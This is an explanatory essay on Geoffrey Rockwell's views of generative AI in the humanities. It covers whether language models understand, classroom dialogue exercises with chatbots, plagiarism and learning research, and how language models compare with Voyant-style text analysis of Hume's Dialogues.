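# Geoffrey Rockwell on generative AI in humanities teaching and research

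## Who Rockwell is and what he thinks language models are

Geoffrey Rockwell is a philosopher and digital humanist at the University of Alberta. Digital humanities uses computing to study literature, history and philosophy, and also studies computing itself using the methods of the humanities. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, Rockwell has written and spoken about what generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other material on request) means for humanities teaching and research. He advises humanists to work with these systems instead of banning them, to distrust their output, and to help evaluate them.

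### Career and writings

Rockwell came to AI through his work on dialogue. He wrote his doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto on philosophical dialogue, and in 2003 published *Defining Dialogue: From Socrates to the Internet*. He has taught at the University of Alberta since 2008, according to the university's *Geoffrey Rockwell*. With Stéfan Sinclair he developed Voyant Tools, a suite of text analysis programs that count, search, compare and display the words of a text or collection. Their book *Hermeneutica* (2016) accompanies it. Rockwell won the Antonio Zampolli Prize in 2022 for "a singular achievement in the digital humanities", according to CIFAR's *Geoffrey Rockwell*.

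In February 2024 CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, named Rockwell a Canada CIFAR AI Chair. The chairs are part of a federal programme to recruit and keep AI researchers, and the early ones went to computer scientists. The University of Alberta's *Leading researcher aims to create a meeting of minds* reports that Rockwell sees his appointment as part of the programme's expansion to other fields. He holds the chair at the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), and Amii's *Geoffrey Rockwell* lists him with the research council of the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

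Most of what he has said about language models is in short pieces: an interview, talk abstracts, blog posts and a 2023 article for The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. The book chapter "Thinking-through the ethics of artificial intelligence" (2025), written with N. Hegde, is longer, and at the time of his appointment he was working on a book about dialogue and AI. He explains what he thinks language models are mainly in a few spoken sentences in the interview, so it is easy to read more theory into them than they contain.

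### How a language model produces text

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then usually trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. *Words as Difference Makers*, a 2026 paper on how such models work, gives an example in which a text ends with "process of knowledge" and the model continues with "acquisition", a comma, "justification", another comma, "and", and "understanding". The model produces these pieces, called tokens, one at a time. Each token is a word, part of a word, or a punctuation mark.

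The steps behind a single token are roughly these, following the account that Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give of the transformer, the standard design:

1. The program converts each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and adds information about the token's position. At this point "bank" has the same vector whether the text concerns rivers or money.
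2. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Attention layers copy relevant information from earlier tokens into the current one, so that "water", "mud" and "fish" nearby push "bank" towards "riverbank". Other layers combine what has arrived and add associated information stored in the model during training.
3. At the top of the stack the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has the score *z*ᵢ, its probability is exp(*z*ᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(*z*) over all tokens.
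4. The program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text, and starts again.

The stored information, including facts and grammar, comes from training, and nobody writes it in by hand. The model predicts the next token of an existing text, and the training procedure measures the error and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce it.

### The claim of December 2023

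In an interview published on 4 December 2023 (Amii 2023), Alona Fyshe, a computing scientist at Alberta, asked Rockwell whether "think" and "understand" are the right words for what language models do. Rockwell answered that it was too late to avoid such words once somebody had coined the phrase "artificial intelligence". He called for enough AI literacy that people know a language model does not understand what they write in the way they do. The model, he said, is "sort of predicting what words should come after".

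He does not set this out as a formal argument, but his remarks contain one:

- A language model predicts words.
- Predicting words is not understanding them, at least not as people do.
- Fluent conversation leads people to assume understanding.
- So people will credit these models with an understanding they lack, unless someone teaches them better.

The point about fluent conversation has the longest history. Rockwell's example is ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1960s. IEEE Spectrum's *Why people demanded privacy to confide in the world's first chatbot* explains that the program scanned a typed sentence for a keyword and used the keyword in a new sentence. It imitated the manner of a therapist. In an exchange that opens Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*, ELIZA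 answers the complaint that men are all alike with "In what way?", a reply that a program can produce without knowing anything about men.

Rockwell retells the story that Weizenbaum's secretary "apparently" asked him to leave the room because her conversation with ELIZA had become very personal. Following the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, he uses the term "ELIZA effect" for the human tendency to credit a program with understanding because it converses fluently. "We have evolved to attribute intelligence where it isn't necessarily there," he told Fyshe.

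The story supports him on the tendency, but it is awkward for his remedy. By Weizenbaum's account the secretary had watched him work on the program for months. She was about as well placed as anyone outside the project to know what it was, and she wanted privacy with it anyway. If AI literacy means being able to state that a model predicts words, the secretary's case suggests that it will not do much. It would have to be something more like a habit, kept up during the conversation itself. Rockwell does not say in the interview which he has in mind. (One anecdote about one person is thin evidence either way.)

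Shrager (2024) argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that Weizenbaum set out to build a research platform rather than a chatbot. He wanted to study human-machine conversation, and in particular how interpretation and misinterpretation work. If so, the secretary's reaction was close to what he meant to study, because she supplied meaning that the program had not put there.

ELIZA shows that the impression of understanding is poor evidence of understanding, since a keyword trick can produce it. This doesn't establish whether another program understands, so the rest of the argument depends on how language models work.

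### Does prediction rule out understanding?

Language models do predict words, but *Seven Perspectives on LLMs* objects to the common statement that they are "just" doing next-token prediction, which is a significant part of training but far from the whole. Later stages of training reward useful answers and completed tasks, so the continuation a model favours need not be the one most typical of the web, although the model still writes one token at a time. Rockwell's phrase, "what words should come after", is loose enough to cover both typical continuations and those favoured by later training.

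The step from prediction to a lack of understanding is much weaker. It treats three questions as one: what task the developers trained the system on, what the system can do, and whether it understands anything. Answering one does not answer the next. Beckmann and Queloz argue that knowing the training task reveals little about *how* a model performs it. A model might come to predict well by counting which words go together, or by building some internal picture of what the text describes. Researchers have to examine the model's internal workings to find out which.

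Their best case is Othello-GPT, a small language model that Li and colleagues trained in 2023 on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the board or the rules. A single move can flip many discs, so the list of moves does not directly show who holds which square. Yet the model almost always produced legal moves, even in games from a quarter of the game tree that the researchers had kept out of its training data.

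Li and colleagues then trained a second, simpler program, called a probe, to read the state of each of the 64 squares from the model's internal activity. Its error rates were as low as 1.7%. Nanda and colleagues later found that an even simpler probe worked if it labelled discs "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". When the researchers altered the internal record of a disc, the model proposed moves that were legal on the altered board and illegal on the real one. This was the most telling result, because it showed that the model was using the record and that the researchers had not merely found a pattern of their own making.

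In a second experiment, Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on addition that wraps round at 113, as hours wrap round at 12, so that 55 + 71 gives 13. At first the network memorized its examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. The researchers found that it had learned a general method. It treats a number *a* as the angle 2π*ka*/113 on a circle, for some whole number *k*, and adds two numbers by adding their angles. It then scores each candidate answer *c* by cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), which is highest when *c* is correct. With one value of *k*, neighbouring numbers score almost as well, so the network combines several values, and only the correct answer scores high on all of them.

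Beckmann and Queloz take understanding to be a grasp of connections between different descriptions of one thing, between facts, and between facts and the principle that unifies them. They find all three in language models, in a functional sense. They acknowledge that Othello is a closed world with 64 squares and perfect information, and that the arithmetic network is a toy model. Othello-GPT also seems to fall back on shortcuts near the end of a game, when tracking the board is no longer useful. Larger models contain similar mechanisms alongside memorization and shallow rules of thumb, and one cannot tell from a fluent answer which of these produced it.

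How strongly these experiments count against Rockwell's claim depends on what he means by it. If he means that predicting words rules out understanding anything, they are strong evidence against him, because prediction produced the internal board and the circular arithmetic. His remark in the interview that the model is "not making a series of associations" also looks plainly wrong, since storing and recalling associations is a large part of what the layers do. But the remark comes from an edited transcript of a conversation, and he may have meant the kind of associations a human reader makes.

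But he mostly says that a model does not understand *the way we do*, and Beckmann and Queloz agree. They describe a mixture of mechanisms running in parallel that differs from human cognition. The remaining dispute is over whether to call this "understanding". Someone who thinks that understanding a poem about grief requires having a life in which people die will not be persuaded by a probe that reads Othello boards. Rockwell does not say whether he holds such a view. He mentions Hubert Dreyfus, who used phenomenology, the philosophical study of lived experience, to criticize early AI, but as an example of how philosophy meets AI rather than as support for his own claim.

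One can also keep Rockwell's caution without his premise. *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), an essay by a statistician, follows the psychologist Alison Gopnik in treating language models as cultural technologies, ways of passing on what other people have written. A spring 2026 talk, *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, describes generative AI as information retrieval and synthesis. On this view, users should ask where the material in an answer comes from and how the arrangement affects it, as they would with a library catalogue or an anthology. This approach suits humanists well and doesn't require proving that language models lack understanding.

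### How near general AI seemed in 2023

Rockwell told Fyshe in the same interview that he disagreed with people who saw language models as a sign that artificial general intelligence, and then superintelligence, was very close. He focused on problems he considered immediate, such as bias and hidden uses of the technology. He was judging the models of 2023, and given the record of 2026, his view looks much too relaxed.

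On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) called the solution "an incredible accomplishment to say the least". OpenAI wrote out its results in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

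On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found working with the company's language model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and tightly limits how much the number of primes below a given point can differ from a standard estimate. Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written in the language. Independent mathematicians ran the proof through several proof-checkers and announced the day after Alpöge's announcement that every step was valid. Alpöge says that he guided the search and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

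In August 2026, Claude made progress on a related question about primes, but not on the Riemann hypothesis itself. Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math* described the hypothesis as "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". The proof came only three months later.

These results show that a language model can do more than repeat what is in its training data, since the data contained no proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The opposite view often accompanies the phrase "just predicting the next word", though Rockwell does not express it in the interview. The results also suggest that general AI was closer than he thought, but he gave no date or test for it, and success in mathematics does not yet mean success at everything. Mathematics has the advantage that a machine can check the answer, which no program can do for a reading of *Hamlet*.

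The proofs show that the model did more than recall a stored answer, but they don't show what it did, so they are limited evidence about whether it understands. Finding out would take the kind of internal examination that researchers gave Othello-GPT. The proof hasn't yet given people much understanding either. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a version mathematicians could read, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

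## Teaching with chatbots: dialogue, cheating and authorship

In February 2023, ten months before his interview with Fyshe, Rockwell proposed a classroom use for language models in an article for The Conversation. Some academics were worrying at the time that ChatGPT would write their students' essays. Rockwell wanted students to converse with chatbots and then study the conversation, an exercise that does not depend on the models understanding anything.

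### The argument from dialogue

The article is short and moves quickly between history and advice. Put in order, its argument is roughly this:

- A speech or an essay cannot adapt to the person who hears or reads it.
- A dialogue can.
- Chatbots make dialogue available to everyone, including students with essays to write.
- So students should learn to use chatbots, and to assess what they get from them.

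The first two steps come from Plato's *Phaedrus*, which contrasts speeches with dialogue. Socrates, though a master of speeches, argues that dialogue is better. He also complains that written words only repeat themselves when a reader questions them, and that they need their author to defend them. Rockwell is more cautious about chatbots, and says only that people "might" adapt them to engage a listener in dialogue.

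Rockwell uses Xenophon, who also wrote Socratic dialogues, to illustrate how Socrates draws out another person's ideas with questions, then turns the conversation round to bring out the opposite view. He also discusses David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779), published when dialogues were the exception in philosophy. Rockwell says that authors kept them for delicate subjects on which they might not want to take a clear position.

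Hume fits the argument badly, because a printed dialogue, like an essay, does not adapt to its reader. Plato's own dialogues do not either. *Words, Words, Words*, in The American Scholar, describes them as pale images of a conversation between people who could react to each other. Rockwell uses "dialogue" for both live conversation and the written genre that represents it, but the *Phaedrus* argument supports only live conversation.

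The genre needs another defence, which Rockwell had supplied twenty years earlier in *Defining Dialogue* (2003). There he treats a dialogue as an event that its author orchestrates for others to overhear. The author is absent, and readers have to judge between characters who stand for different positions. Following the Russian critic Mikhail Bakhtin, he defines dialogue as a unity of diverse voices. On this account, a written dialogue teaches by making its readers judge, whether or not it adapts to them. That seems a better basis for his classroom exercise than the argument in the article.

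Peters, in *Dialogue and Dissemination*, calls dialogue one precious part of the human tool-kit but objects to giving it supreme status. He stages a debate between Socrates and Jesus, whom he takes as the lasting voice for dissemination, or speaking to everyone at once. A hundred readers can argue about the same sentence in an essay, which they can't do with a hundred private chats. Rockwell can accept this, since he still wants students to produce a coherent piece of writing at the end.

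### The exercise

In the article Rockwell says only that he asks students to generate dialogues with different chatbots. The University of Alberta account of February 2024 adds that they wrote questions for an ethics professor he had created. Combining the two gives something like this sequence:

1. The student writes a series of questions meant to start a fruitful conversation on ethics.
2. The student puts them to the chatbot and records the exchange.
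3. The student judges how far to believe the answers.
4. The class discusses what a dialogue is supposed to do, how one scripts an effective one, and how to assess it.
5. The student rereads ancient dialogues to see how they work as drama.

The last two steps are the most distinctive. Someone who has just got three pages of even-tempered prose from a chatbot is well placed to notice how often Plato's characters sulk, interrupt or change their minds. *Notes on Dialogue*, an essay on discussion, offers one way of doing the assessment. It contrasts Thrasymachus in Plato's *Republic*, who argues to win points and applause, with Socrates, who argues to find something out. A student could mark which of the two each turn in a transcript resembles.

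The exercise reverses the usual roles. Plato's Socrates mostly asks the questions, and the other person discovers that he doesn't know what he thought he knew. According to Berneval's *On Rockwell on Dialogue* (2008), a reader's notes on Rockwell's *A Unity of Voices*, readers come close to identifying with the humiliated respondent or with the questioner, then break away and leave some bad reasoning behind. Rockwell's students play the questioner. They practise asking questions, which is difficult and worth learning, but their own opinions aren't tested unless they tell the chatbot to question them back. The article doesn't discuss this step, which would be easy to add.

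### The ethics professor and its landlord

Rockwell built the professor on Character.AI, a service where users create fictional characters for themselves and others to talk to. He invited readers to question it but told them not to trust everything it said, since the site warns that its characters' statements are made up. He added that readers might get it to admit that pretending to be human to fool people is unethical, which he had tried and failed to do.

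One objection to learning from such a character is that it has no position of its own. Chatbots often agree with whoever is typing. Rockwell does not explain why this one held out, but the service had probably set it up to stay in character. Either way, the student learns little from whether the chatbot concedes, because it may concede to a bad argument.

The best reply is that Hume's characters hold no positions of their own either. Hume gave them their positions, and readers judge the arguments without asking whether anybody sincerely believes them. This reply works well for the recorded dialogue but less well for the live conversation, when the ELIZA effect is strongest. It also leaves out the care with which Hume chose what each character would say, which a student has to supply when editing the transcript.

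Rockwell pointed out that users could question the professor and record a dialogue, which they could not do with "any old textbook". But a chatbot, unlike a textbook, can become unavailable when the company behind it fails. On 12 October 2026 Character.AI's owner announced in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it had filed for bankruptcy and would close the platform if it found no suitable buyer. The company had faced several lawsuits from families who said that their teenage children had killed or harmed themselves after using the platform, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

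On 2 December the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC the winner of an auction for the platform, with a bid of over $32 million. In its notice, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company promises that existing users will keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, except for users under 18, whose accounts and data will not transfer. The sale still needs court approval, and a hearing is set for 7 and 8 December.

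So the professor may well survive, but a teacher relying on it would have spent seven weeks of the autumn term not knowing whether it would. Privacy is a separate problem. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reported on an earlier version of the deal that depended on a court order to move users' conversations without asking them again. Students discussing ethics are likely to write about their own lives, and they would not have expected a bankruptcy court to decide who gets what they wrote.

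This weakens Rockwell's case only a little, because he has students use several chatbots and the exercise would work on any of them. A teacher could save the character's description and the transcripts outside the service, and tell students to leave out personal matters.

### The answer to plagiarism

Rockwell suggests responding to concerns about plagiarism by training students to work with AI writing assistants. Students would use chatbots to get ideas, find other approaches to a topic and help research questions, then edit the results into one coherent piece. He would also teach them to be careful about the credibility of chatbot output.

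This removes one kind of cheating by permitting it. Mouser, in *Writing with ChatGPT*, thinks that using a language model is probably cheating on the assignments teachers usually set, but finds it hard to see why one should never be used in academic work. If that is right, changing the assignment is a reasonable response. Many universities leave the choice to the teacher. Toronto Metropolitan University tells students to assume that AI is prohibited in assessments unless the instructor explicitly says otherwise, as its student newspaper The Eyeopener reports.

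Others reply that the assignment has a purpose. Bret Devereaux, a historian writing in the same month as Rockwell, argued in ACOUP's *Collections* (2023) that people who think ChatGPT "solves" essay writing misunderstand what essay writing is for. Dunsworth (2025), in *On Generative AI in the Classroom*, complains that professors discuss only two choices, giving up or giving in, and wants them to stand up to the technology instead. On Rockwell's list, the chatbot helps with getting ideas and finding alternative approaches, which are a large part of what students practice when they write an essay.

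Rockwell's answer, training students to think through dialogue, is also dated because it doesn't address students who take no part in the dialogue. In 2023 a student who wanted a chatbot to do the work still had to paste in the question and copy out the reply. In February 2026 a company launched Einstein AI, promising, according to Times Higher Education's *Is mass cheating the inevitable result of AI’s rise?*, that it would log in every day, watch a student's lectures, join the class discussions, write the papers and submit the homework.

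### Whom a comment reaches

Near the start of the article, Rockwell asks, "Who are we responding to when we comment on an essay or article?" He does not answer directly but turns to how people might learn with chatbots. His views on authorship have to be inferred mostly from what he does.

Rockwell quotes the AI built into Lex.page, a writing tool, three times and identifies it as the source each time. The first quotation digresses into customer service and fraud detection, but the label makes clear that the digression isn't Rockwell's. The third supplies the article's whole description of Xenophon's Socrates, yet it cites no passage and would fit Plato's Socrates just as well. The label shows where this description came from, but someone still has to check whether it is true. Rockwell introduces it with "explained" and does not say whether he checked it, although he tells students in the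 same article to assess such statements.

A hypothetical student, Ana, can illustrate how far Rockwell's position extends. She has to write 1,500 words on whether Socrates is right to distrust writing, as he does in the *Phaedrus*.

Suppose a student decides that Plato is wrong and asks a chatbot for the best objections to her view. She drops one objection because it relies on a passage Plato never wrote, answers another, and writes every sentence herself. Rockwell's article recommends using chatbots in almost exactly this way.

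Suppose instead that the chatbot drafts six paragraphs. Ana throws out two, checks the others against Plato's text and rewrites them to form a coherent essay. This too seems acceptable to Rockwell, since he wants students to edit the chatbot's output into a whole. His own practice suggests that she should mark the borrowed wording, although he never makes that a rule for students. Nobis (2023) is stricter, arguing in *What are we going to do about ChatGPT?* that ChatGPT shouldn't do anything for students that they can't do themselves. Ana would meet that standard only if she could have drafted the paragraphs alone, and the finished essay doesn't show whether she could.

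A student might instead paste in the question and submit the reply unread. Nothing in the article supports this use of a chatbot, in which she neither holds a conversation nor assesses anything.

Ana's teacher might write in the margin, "Where does Socrates say this?" Ana can answer if she wrote the essay herself, or if she checked the drafted paragraph in question. If she submitted the chatbot's reply unread, nobody can answer, and her essay has the problem Socrates complained of, because it has no author to defend it. So one possible answer to Rockwell's question is that a comment reaches whoever can answer for the text. Rockwell doesn't say this, but it fits his labelling and his preference for dialogue.

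It also suggests a response to the objection that skill with AI does not show what a student can do alone. Crawford (2026) argues that generative AI did not cause a crisis in assessment but exposed the limits of judging learning by finished products such as essays. A teacher would learn a good deal more from a ten-minute conversation with the student about the essay, without a chatbot, but most teachers don't have time to do this for a class of 200.

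### What experiments show about learning

Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task, such as drafting or summarizing, to a tool. Experiments can test whether it replaces learning, and by late 2026 there were enough of them to draw some conclusions. Walker, Fesler and colleagues reviewed them in Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, published on 10 November 2026. Their repository held 1,686 papers at the end of June, and they count 52 with strong causal evidence, most of them randomized trials. Despite the title, most of the new studies took place in colleges and universities.

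The review finds that AI seems likelier to help students who have it explain unfamiliar material than students who have it do their work for them, although neither use helps consistently. The experiment closest to Rockwell's proposal is by Contractor and Reyes, who had 211 American undergraduates learn an unfamiliar technical topic and write an analytical essay, using either AI or traditional resources. The AI group knew more about the topic, both immediately and a week later. But students who had mainly used AI to draft their essays wrote better ones only while they had it, and the advantage disappeared when they later wrote unaided. (This last comparison is exploratory, and it does not establish that the way students used AI made the difference.)

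Of the uses Rockwell lists, researching a question with a chatbot looks like the kind that can help. Editing the chatbot's prose into an essay is closer to the kind whose benefits disappear, and the evidence supports this part of his advice least.

Two studies have conflicting results on dialogue as a teaching method. Cao and colleagues found that college students learned more from a chatbot that immediately gave the answer and an explanation than from one that began with encouragement and hints. Earlier, Bastani and colleagues found that Turkish high school students who practised with a hint-giving tutor did better on an exam than those who practised with a general-purpose chatbot. The hints in the Turkish study drew on guidance from teachers, which may matter more than whether the tutor withholds the answer.

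Rockwell also wants students to be sceptical, and a small experiment with 42 undergraduates suggests one way to encourage this. Islam and colleagues told some students to answer each question themselves before consulting AI, and others to verify what it gave them. Those who answered first rated the AI as less credible than students with unrestricted access did, while the verifiers' ratings did not differ significantly from those of the unrestricted group. Lower ratings don't necessarily mean that students judged the AI more accurately, but it would take little effort to have Rockwell's students write down their own answers before they question the ethics professor.

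Students in several of the experiments liked working with AI but learned no more from it, so their enthusiasm is a poor guide to whether it helps them learn. Positive summaries of the research are not much more reliable. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit that found serious flaws in studies pooling the evidence on AI in education. In *The education of an AI skeptic*, the economist David Deming (2026), a self-described sceptic, explains that he found clear harm from unguided use in the few good studies available in January 2026, but by November had read more than 75 and saw "some cause for optimism". Much of the new work in the Stanford review concerns science and programming rather than the humanities, and it does not yet show whether any gains last.

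### The case for refusal

The linguist Emily M. Bender thinks that humanists should not run such exercises at all. In *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, a lecture given at the University of Washington in February, Bender (2026) urges them to resist calls to use AI in teaching and research. She objects partly to how companies make AI, citing the environmental damage of data centres, the taking of data, and the hidden labour of the people who label it. Her other reasons concern the purpose of the humanities and bear directly on Rockwell's work.

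In her account, communication is a joint activity in which people use words to convey their intentions and work out each other's, and the meaning is not in the text. In her example, someone wonders aloud whether to take an umbrella and asks if it is raining. The other person says yes. The first says, "Oh, so you do think I should take my umbrella," and the second replies, "I didn't say that." They are negotiating what the second speaker has committed herself to. If dialogue requires such joint activity, a student typing to a chatbot isn't having a dialogue, and the third step of Rockwell's argument fails.

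Rockwell's 2003 account gives him a partial answer. The characters in a written dialogue also make no commitments, and the joint activity takes place between the author and the readers. A transcript that students edit and argue over together can meet Bender's standard even if the chat that produced it does not. This supports the exercise as a way of making and studying texts, but not the suggestion that a chatbot can adapt to a student as Socrates could.

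It does not answer Bender's point about the costs. Critics of refusal tend to miss its practical side, which is that each refusal, Bender argues, makes the next one easier, for oneself and for others. She also quotes a group of writing scholars who insist that their refusal comes from knowledge of their discipline, not fear of change. In support of her case, she told her audience that AI surrounds them because of investment and not technical advances. That claim is hard to maintain after the mathematical proofs of that autumn, but her account of communication doesn't depend on it.

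Rockwell's own university is debating who should decide on the use of AI in teaching. Arts Squared's *Taking Out Humans* (2026), published on a blog for the Faculty of Arts, objects that senior administrators unilaterally approved a pilot of the AI product LearnWise. It also raises the question of when letting students use AI for coursework begins to reduce what they learn and what their degrees are worth. Rockwell's exercise is easier to defend or drop than the pilot because it is a teacher's choice for one class.

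A student in that class might still object on Bender's grounds, and the teacher could let a classmate play the ethics professor instead of the chatbot. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, would probably prefer that. In *Does AI deliver?*, Downes (2026) commented on a course chatbot at Duke University. He conceded that some interaction is better than none, but said that he can talk to AI whenever he likes, while people taking the same course are harder to find. If the class ran both versions, it could compare the transcripts and see what the chatbot had added.

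## Language models in text analysis and interpretation

Rockwell was using computers to analyze texts long before students had chatbots. *Hermeneutica*, his 2016 book with Stéfan Sinclair, explains how a scholar gets from a word count to an interpretation, which is an argument for what a text means, based on evidence that other readers can check and dispute. Although the book appeared six years before ChatGPT, its account is detailed enough to apply to language models.

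### From a count to an argument

The book alternates theory chapters with worked examples called interludes, which Sinclair and Rockwell have put online with working Voyant panels. One interlude compares two speeches on race, and another studies Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*.

A program that counts words cannot answer "What does Hume think of scepticism?" The scholar has to turn this into a question about words, such as how often "sceptic" occurs, where, near which other words and in whose speeches. In the Hume interlude, available in full on the Voyant Tools site, Rockwell and Sinclair call this formalizing the question. They consider it the hard part, and also a way of thinking about the text before using a computer.

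Voyant can then display the results in several ways. A frequency list gives the count for each word, and a trend graph plots how often a word occurs from the beginning of the text to the end. A concordance lists each occurrence of a word with a few words on either side. Another display shows a word's collocates, the words that tend to occur near it.

These displays can reveal a pattern, but somebody has to judge what it means. Voyant's main screen therefore has the text in the centre, so that a scholar can move from a point on a graph to the sentences behind it. The scholar forms a claim from those sentences, uses it to choose other words to look for, and goes back to the counts.

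Critics objected to such tools early on. In a 1968 review of a program called the General Inquirer, which Rockwell and Sinclair quote in *The Beginnings of Content Analysis*, James D. Merriman warned that researchers could put their hypotheses into the data and pull them out again "like rabbits from a hat". Going back to the passages is only a partial defence. It can show that a word means something unexpected in context, but not what a different list of words would have found, so other scholars need to see the list and try their own.

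Spyral, an extension of Voyant that Rockwell and Sinclair were developing when Sinclair died in 2020, makes this easier. Rockwell (2024), in *Voyant Tools*, describes it as a notebook that combines blocks of text explaining the scholar's reasoning with blocks of code that do the analysis. The interactive results stay on the same page. A user can start by exporting a graph from Voyant, then change its settings, and eventually write new code in JavaScript. Other people can open a shared notebook or edit their own copy. Land, MacDonald and Rockwell (2021), in *Spyral Notebooks as a Supplement to Voyant Tools*, suggest that this helps students think through an analysis.

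### Scepticism in Hume's *Dialogues*

Hume never speaks in his own voice in the *Dialogues*. A narrator, Pamphilus, reports a conversation among Philo, a sceptic; Cleanthes, who thinks the design of nature proves God's existence; and Demea, a strict believer. Philo spends most of the book attacking arguments for God. But in part 12 he professes a deep sense of religion, and Pamphilus concludes that Cleanthes came nearest to the truth. Readers have long argued over whether Hume sides with Philo.

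Rockwell and Sinclair began by splitting the text by speaker and counting each one's words. Philo has 23,085 words, two-thirds of the total, while Cleanthes has 7,455 and Demea 3,998. If quantity is a sign of authority, Philo is the character Hume wants readers to take most seriously. But the count doesn't reveal the reversal in part 12, because it doesn't measure what the characters say.

They then searched for the pattern "s[ck]eptic", which finds both spellings with any ending. The matches are most frequent in the opening parts and then taper off. Cleanthes uses these words most in proportion to how much he speaks. Philo speaks three times as many words, so he could use "sceptic" twice as often as Cleanthes and still have the lower rate.

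The collocates suggested why Cleanthes keeps returning to the subject. Near "scepticism" his speeches contain "violence", "conduct", "ridiculous" and "pretended", mostly complaints about how sceptics behave rather than about their logic. The concordance led to an early passage where Cleanthes says they will find out how sincere Philo is when the company breaks up, by watching whether he leaves through the door or the window. It also led to a later speech where Cleanthes tells Philo that his inquisitive disposition suppresses his good sense. Pamphilus reports that Philo was "a little embarrassed and confounded", and that Demea saved him by interrupting.

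Rockwell and Sinclair argue from these passages that Philo answers the insult through his conduct. He remains good company throughout, and in part 12 he gives ground as a considerate guest might in his friend's house and in front of his friend's pupil. They add that a consistent sceptic should also doubt scepticism. On this reading, the reversal is part of Hume's portrait of a reasonable sceptic, while other interpreters have taken it as a ploy to protect Hume from religious critics. Counts cannot settle this dispute, but they led Rockwell and Sinclair to a moment of silence they might have passed over. The two concede that any close reader might have noticed it.

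Even that modest claim needs some caution, because a note to the chapter calls its story an "artifice" and not a record of what they did. The research began in the 1990s, and *Watching Scepticism* (Rockwell and Bradley 1995) had already presented work on visualizing the *Dialogues*. Rockwell therefore already knew the text very well at the point where the book describes him discovering things in it.

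The chapter also places Philo's embarrassment at the end of part 4, but in Hume's text it comes near the end of part 3. The mistake probably arose because some of the Voyant displays count Pamphilus's introductory letter as section 1, which raises every later number by one. It does not affect the argument, and readers can check the location by searching an edition for "embarrassed and confounded".

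### The same question for a language model

A scholar could, for example, give a language model the same text and ask how Hume treats scepticism, without having to reword the question. In 2016 Rockwell and Sinclair wrote that software could not summarize a theme as a human would, but this is no longer a safe assumption. Piper (2026), in *Generative AI Doesn’t Replace Theory. It Makes Theory More Important Than Ever*, observes that scholars can ask models to identify much higher-level humanistic constructs than before. Stanford University (2026) describes researchers using language models on millions of documents, from company earnings calls to historical records.

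The model's answer might be that Cleanthes attacks scepticism as a pose, that Philo loses his composure early, and that Philo reverses his position at the end out of either prudence or good manners. This is more useful as a first answer than a word count because it includes the reversal, but it is harder to check.

*Traceability.* Every number in Voyant leads back to a list of occurrences. A model can also quote passages, and a search will confirm whether the quotations are real, but it is much harder to find out why the model quoted them. If the scholar asks, the model generates an explanation that may not match what happened inside it. The answer may also draw on the training data, which probably includes a good deal of commentary on Hume and might include the interlude from *Hermeneutica*. One way to test for this is to delete part 12 of the *Dialogues* from the file and ask how Philo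 behaves at the end. If the model still reports the reversal, it is drawing on its training data and not on the file.

The same text, search pattern and counting rules give the same count every time. Two runs of a language model can differ in wording and sometimes in substance, and the company may withdraw the model. The scholar can record the prompt and the model's version, ask the same question ten times, and report how many of the answers mention Philo's silence. Voyant has a milder version of this problem, because somebody has to maintain it. Rockwell recalls that its predecessor HyperPo became harder and harder to maintain, and that an earlier portal relied on unstable services at other institutions.

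A search for "sceptic" misses a speech that expresses doubt without using the word, and it counts ironic and sincere uses alike. A language model can find such a speech and recognise irony, but it can also invent a quotation or repeat a commonplace about Hume in confident prose. To compare the two methods fairly, a scholar could first ask several readers to mark every passage they consider relevant, then calculate each method's recall (the share of relevant passages it found) and precision (the share of its results that are relevant). If the readers marked 40 passages and a method returned 30, including 25 of those 40, its recall would be 62.5% and its precision about 83%. These measures would mean little if the readers could not agree on what to mark, as is often the case with irony.

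A scholar can also have the model write code instead of an interpretation. LINCS, a Canadian research infrastructure that uses Spyral, warns newcomers that the tool requires a basic understanding of JavaScript. A model can write the JavaScript, and once the code is in the notebook, the result no longer depends on the model. This approach seems to fit Rockwell's methods best, although the scholar must still interpret the counts and graphs it produces.

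### Rockwell on AI in research

Rockwell's talk for DADH 2026, a digital humanities conference in Taiwan, is more positive about using AI in research than his 2023 remarks might suggest. The abstract mentions several dangers, but also "significant opportunities" for improving digital humanities research with AI. He says he will discuss how to use AI carefully and some projects he is involved in, which the abstract does not name.

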